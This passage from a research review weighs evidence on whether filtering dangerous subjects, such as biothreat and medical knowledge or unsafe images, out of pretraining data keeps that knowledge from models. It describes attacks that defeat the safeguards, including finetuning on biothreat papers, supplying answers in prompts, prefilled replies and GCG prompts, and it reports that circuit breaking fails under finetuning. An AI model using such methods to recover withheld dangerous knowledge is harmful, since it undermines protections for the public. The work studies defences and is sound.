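Filtered models trained on real text have not shown the same thing so far. Models trained on real text with a dangerous subject filtered out have less knowledge of it than unfiltered models, and in the best studies they do no better than chance on some tests. The strongest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models showed almost no knowledge of biological threats and resisted long finetuning on text about them. MedSafetyWorld's filtered model, by contrast, answered three in ten harmful questions correctly.

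The most likely explanation is that filters on real text remove most of a subject, while MedSafetyWorld's Filtering keeps a forward statement of every fact it withholds. None of the studies on real text tests this directly. Some filtered models still produce harmful images or agree to harmful requests, but a model can do either without knowing any particular withheld fact.

### Testing for biothreat knowledge

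O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the final stage of 50 billion contained more instructional and specialist material. To build their keyword list, they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Their strong filter dropped every document with two or more of these terms. Their weak filter did the same for the web text, but in the final stage it kept such documents if a classifier judged them harmless. In that stage, the weak filter dropped 4.96% of documents and the strong filter dropped 9.36%.

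O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard version is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they made two stricter versions. The first contains the 868 questions that remained after they discarded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The second contains 1,076 questions, which they showed without the options, and they checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability.

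The filtered models scored at chance when the answer options were hidden. They scored lower than the unfiltered model when the options were visible, but higher than models finetuned with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text.

The score with hidden options makes inference on the scale of MedSafetyWorld unlikely. A model that knew 30.60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 48% on a four-option test, compared with 25% for guessing alone. With 1,076 questions, even a model that knew only 4% of the answers would probably have scored detectably above chance.

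Refusals can't explain the low scores either. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models no instruction training, so the models had never learned to decline a question. The experiment is therefore close to the no-refusal control that MedSafetyWorld lacks.

When O'Brien and colleagues finetuned the filtered models on benign text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the models' biothreat scores stayed the same, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. In MedSafetyWorld, by contrast, the filtered model answered 43.20% of the harmful questions correctly after benign finetuning. But that model had refusals that finetuning could remove, and it may have had extra practice at reversing facts, neither of which was true of the biothreat models.

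The unfiltered model did not know very much, though. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it reached 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio, 4 points above the score from always picking the longest answer. Even if the model used no such tricks, 50% corresponds to knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. A model of the same size that never read the relevant documents was unlikely to work out many of those answers.

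### How quickly does the knowledge come back?

O'Brien and colleagues also finetuned the filtered models on the 24,453 biothreat documents that had supplied the keywords. They made two passes, totalling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pretraining.

This is a relearning test, since the finetuning text teaches the subject of the questions. If the filtered models had held the answers in some hidden form, a little finetuning should have recovered them. The slow recovery is therefore good evidence that filtering leaves much less knowledge behind than refusal training or unlearning does. It is weaker evidence that filtering leaves none, because O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how fast the same models learn comparable facts that could not be inferred from the text left after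 filtering.

A determined attacker could run 10,000 steps without much difficulty. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and running it for longer would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

An attacker can also skip the finetuning and put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, so they knew enough general biology to understand it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from answering well this way, but no combination of defences withstood finetuning and abstracts together. The abstracts contained the answers, so the experiment did not test whether a filtered model could work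 out an answer from separate premises, which would have been closer to MedSafetyWorld.

### Removing medicine one token at a time

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared three filters. The first dropped whole medical documents. The second, loss masking, kept medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them. The third, removal, also replaced those tokens in the input with a placeholder.

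Removal had by far the largest effect. The biggest model trained this way predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They also gave far worse answers to consumers' health questions. With token filtering, the answers were 10 times less correct than the unfiltered model's according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times less correct according to a figure caption.

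To measure relearning, Rathi and Radford finetuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's representations of a subject. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the amount of finetuning text needed was:

| Method | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
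| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Removal | 13 |

Document filtering was only slightly better than unlearning here, although it worked so well for O'Brien and colleagues. The two results are hard to compare because one measures answers to questions and the other measures the prediction of medical prose, which also depends on vocabulary and style.

The difference between loss masking and removal is more relevant to latent knowledge. Neither model was trained to predict the tokens that the classifier marked as medical, but the loss-masked model, which still received them as input, needed less than a quarter as much finetuning as the removal model. Processing the terms in context may have taught it something about what they mean, a risk that Rathi and Radford raise when they describe the method. But the removal model had never received those tokens as input, so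 part of its delay may have come from learning to process them.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues trained models in pairs, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They replaced the removed text with examples from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of examples. The drop in accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% is small, and each figure is uncertain by 0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the one-third reduction in accuracy above chance is uncertain by about 6 percentage points. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

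The source of the remaining 5.8 points above chance is unclear. The filtered model could have learned dangerous facts from documents that the classifier missed. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their filter's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. The filtered model could also have inferred some answers or used cues in the wording of the options. Picking the longest answer scores far higher on the biology questions than either of Chen and colleagues' models did on their test, so cues alone could account for several points.

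Chen and colleagues did not finetune the filtered model to see how much of the lost accuracy would return, but list this as future work. Their study therefore supports the claim that filtering reduces what a model can state, but gives no evidence about whether the missing knowledge was latent.

### Unsafe images from pools labelled safe

*No Safe Dose* seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on pools with different shares of unsafe images. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe images. A classifier judged 26.4% of the generated images unsafe when 9.6% of the training pool was unsafe, 20.6% when 1.2% was, and 16.6% when the same classifier found no unsafe images in the pool. With ordinary prompts, the rate was about 1% for every model.

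In a majority vote, three other classifiers labelled 1.0% of the 7.85 million images in the 0% pool unsafe, or about 78,500 images. *No Safe Dose* argues that this is far too few to explain the output, but in the same experiments, a pool with 96,000 unsafe images produced a rate 4 points higher than the filtered pool, so a similar number of missed images could matter.

The rate fell only to 13.6% when the researchers excluded every image that any of the four classifiers flagged. This stricter pool provides better evidence against leakage, because leakage could explain the remaining rate only through images that all four classifiers missed. With a pool of real web images filtered by one classifier, the rate was 23.1%.

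Image generators also get knowledge from their text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the generator and had already been trained on other data that these filters didn't cover. When the researchers used an encoder trained to suppress unsafe concepts, the rate dropped to 9.6%. Deleting the signal for unsafe content from the original encoder's output didn't help, so they suspect that the generator itself combines safe elements into unsafe pictures.

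That is plausible, since a generator that can draw a man, a knife and a pool of red liquid has most of what it needs to draw a stabbing. This loosely resembles composition, but the picture requires no specific fact, so it is not evidence that a language model could recover the name of a compound or a step in a procedure.

### Does a model that complies know anything?

SafeLM is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, released with *Safety Pretraining*. Its developers filtered its pretraining text, rewrote harmful passages, and added refusals and moral lessons. It refused nearly all direct requests, but after Li and colleagues finetuned it on harmful requests with harmful answers, it complied more than 75% of the time. Their SRP model was much more resistant to the same finetuning.

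Li and colleagues see SafeLM's vulnerability to prefilled replies and GCG prompts as consistent with their finding that filtering and rewriting don't prevent unsafe generalization. This is weak evidence, because SafeLM's developers never tried to keep it ignorant of dangerous facts. Like MedSafetyWorld's Rewrite model, it was trained on reworded passages that were meant to keep the facts. It could repeat a dangerous fact from one of those passages, or from a harmful passage that the classifier missed, without inferring anything.

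The measure is also wrong for this purpose because the judge can count a useless reply as compliance. The finetuning attack makes this problem worse by teaching the model what harmful answers look like.

Experiments on the same training method provide more direct evidence that a model's compliance with harmful requests can rise without a rise in its dangerous knowledge. *Safety Pretraining* reports a test in which a model was pretrained only on text with the best safety score, then given the usual safety training and finetuned on school mathematics. Its attack success rate was 43.8%, compared with 38.8% for a model pretrained on unfiltered text. Removing dangerous text is unlikely to have given the model more dangerous knowledge, so it must have become more willing to comply with harmful requests or worse at recognising them.

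Sam and colleagues found something similar when they varied how long they trained a model on only safe text before adding rewritten passages and refusals. Under ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text complied most with harmful requests. It also correctly answered just 6.0% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on the full mix from the start. TriviaQA doesn't test dangerous knowledge, but the result is a reason not to use compliance to estimate a model's knowledge.

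### Facts and dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensities. They define knowledge as precise facts that a model can learn only from a small subset of documents, and propensities as general tendencies that need no precise knowledge, such as being toxic or attempting to comply with harmful requests. A model can pick up an insulting tone from many ordinary texts, but it is unlikely to produce a particular laboratory finding unless it has read about it. A model may even need to see some toxic text before it can learn to avoid toxicity, which would explain why safe-only pretraining backfired for SafeLM's developers.

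The hypothesis fits much of the evidence. Filtering worked best on biothreat questions and medical exams, and worst on tests of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues checked the contrast by attacking variants of SafeLM, and found that the filtered variants did not consistently resist finetuning better than unfiltered models.

*No Safe Dose* offers a loose parallel within a single experiment. Models produced more nudity and sexual content when the training pool contained more of it, but their output of hate and self-harm content showed no clear relationship with the share of unsafe images. The paper suggests that drawing nudity requires specific visual knowledge, while whether a scene is hateful depends on context.

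Rathi and Radford found another reason why facts and dispositions might respond differently to filtering. They trained their filtered models to refuse health questions, and the model trained with removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without becoming noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary requests. They suggest this was because the model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That distinction doesn't help a model recognise toxicity, because toxic remarks mostly consist of familiar words.

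MedSafetyWorld is the difficult case for the hypothesis, because a compound's name is a very precise fact, yet the filtered model often produced a correct one. This result fits the hypothesis only if we take seriously its condition that the fact appear only in a small subset of documents. The reverse-unsafe passages linked vorprilidon to diminished mental clarity, but the forward passages stated the same link in 1,400 wordings, and Filtering kept them all. So even a precise fact can be hard to remove if the remaining text carries the same information.

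### Are the missing facts derivable from what remains?

A second account explicitly predicts that filtering will fail when the model can derive the removed facts from the remaining text, and succeed when it can't.

| What the filter removed | Related material it kept | Do the removed facts follow from it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-unsafe text in MedSafetyWorld | Forward statements of the same facts | Yes, by design | 30.60% correct on the prefill test |
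| All text with unsafe outcomes in MedSafetyWorld | Facts about safe outcomes | No, by design | Close to zero |
| Documents with biothreat terms | Other biology | Probably seldom | Chance level with options hidden |
| Medical tokens | Biology | Probably seldom | About chance on two medical exams |
| Documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Other science | Unknown | 5.8 points above chance, down from 8.7 |
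| Images labelled unsafe | Safe images of people and objects | Often, by combining them | 13.6% to 23.1% unsafe under mostly adversarial prompts |

The pattern fits the account, but only the two MedSafetyWorld rows come from an experiment that controlled what was derivable. The other entries in the third column are judgements, and a defender of the account could easily revise them after seeing a filter fail by saying that the facts must have been derivable. To test the account fairly, someone would have to rate the questions for derivability before running the model.

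WMDP-Bio would suit such a test because its questions seem to vary in this respect. One sample question asks which mutations researchers observed in a bird flu experiment, and a model couldn't infer that result from general biology. Another asks what properties a biological agent needs to be effective as a weapon, and a well-read person could probably work out a fair answer. The account predicts that a filtered model will do better on the second kind of question. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish separate scores for the two kinds.

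Comparing O'Brien and colleagues' two filters partly tests whether harmless-looking premises matter. The weak filter kept documents that used biothreat terms but looked harmless to the classifier, and these documents probably contain useful premises. If such premises mattered a great deal, the model trained with the weak filter should know more than the other model. O'Brien and colleagues largely discuss the two models as one successful approach, so any difference was probably modest. The test is only partial because both models were trained with the same documents removed from the first 500 billion tokens, and the extra documents appeared only in the last stage of training.

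Medicine is a better test in one respect, since Rathi and Radford deliberately kept biology in the training data. Their models were trained on text about cells, hormones and infection, but still failed the medical exams. Although some medical answers follow from physiology, many don't, such as which of several similar drugs doctors prefer for a given condition. The models were also small and may have been unable to draw the inferences the text allowed.

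That last possibility exposes a weakness in the account, because "derivable" can mean either that the facts follow logically or that a particular model can work them out. Coda-Forno and colleagues' models failed to reverse facts even though the reversals followed trivially. So for filtering to fail, the model must also be able to make the inference, which depends on the wording and order of the text, on training, and perhaps on the model's size.

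Repetition could also explain the gap between the synthetic and real-text results. Each remaining fact appears hundreds of times in MedSafetyWorld, while a useful premise may appear in only a handful of documents in a web corpus. A model trained on real text might fail to infer a fact because it never properly learned the premises. If so, a developer could restore some of the missing knowledge by later training the model on more biology, without adding any dangerous documents.

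### What might change with scale and written reasoning?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, measuring each filtered model against an unfiltered one. Both kinds of model got better at predicting medical text with size, but the filtered ones improved more slowly. The widening gap is therefore compatible with larger filtered models knowing more medicine in absolute terms, as one might expect if larger models infer more from the remaining text.

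Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that the filter missed or that a search tool put in its prompt. Their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters, so their results can't rule this out.

The other 2026 experiments don't test whether larger language models derive more of the facts that a filter removed. *No Safe Dose* trained an image generator on the filtered pool that was three times as large as its smaller model, but the rates of unsafe images were almost the same, at 16.3% for the larger model and 16.6% for the smaller. Li and colleagues trained web-text models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters and measured their compliance. They measured correct answers about withheld facts only in MedSafetyWorld, with a 135-million-parameter model.

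They also do not test filtered models that reason in writing before answering. The closest evidence is Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment, in which a reasoning model sometimes found a celebrity's name by searching its own memory. That search depends on forward facts, so if a filter removed the whole subject, the model would have nothing to check its candidates against.

Rathi and Radford see written reasoning as an advantage for developers. If a model has to work through a dangerous problem step by step because it lacks the knowledge to answer at once, a classifier that reads those steps has more chances to detect and stop the attempt. This helps only where the developer controls how people use the model, because someone who has downloaded the weights can run it without the classifier.
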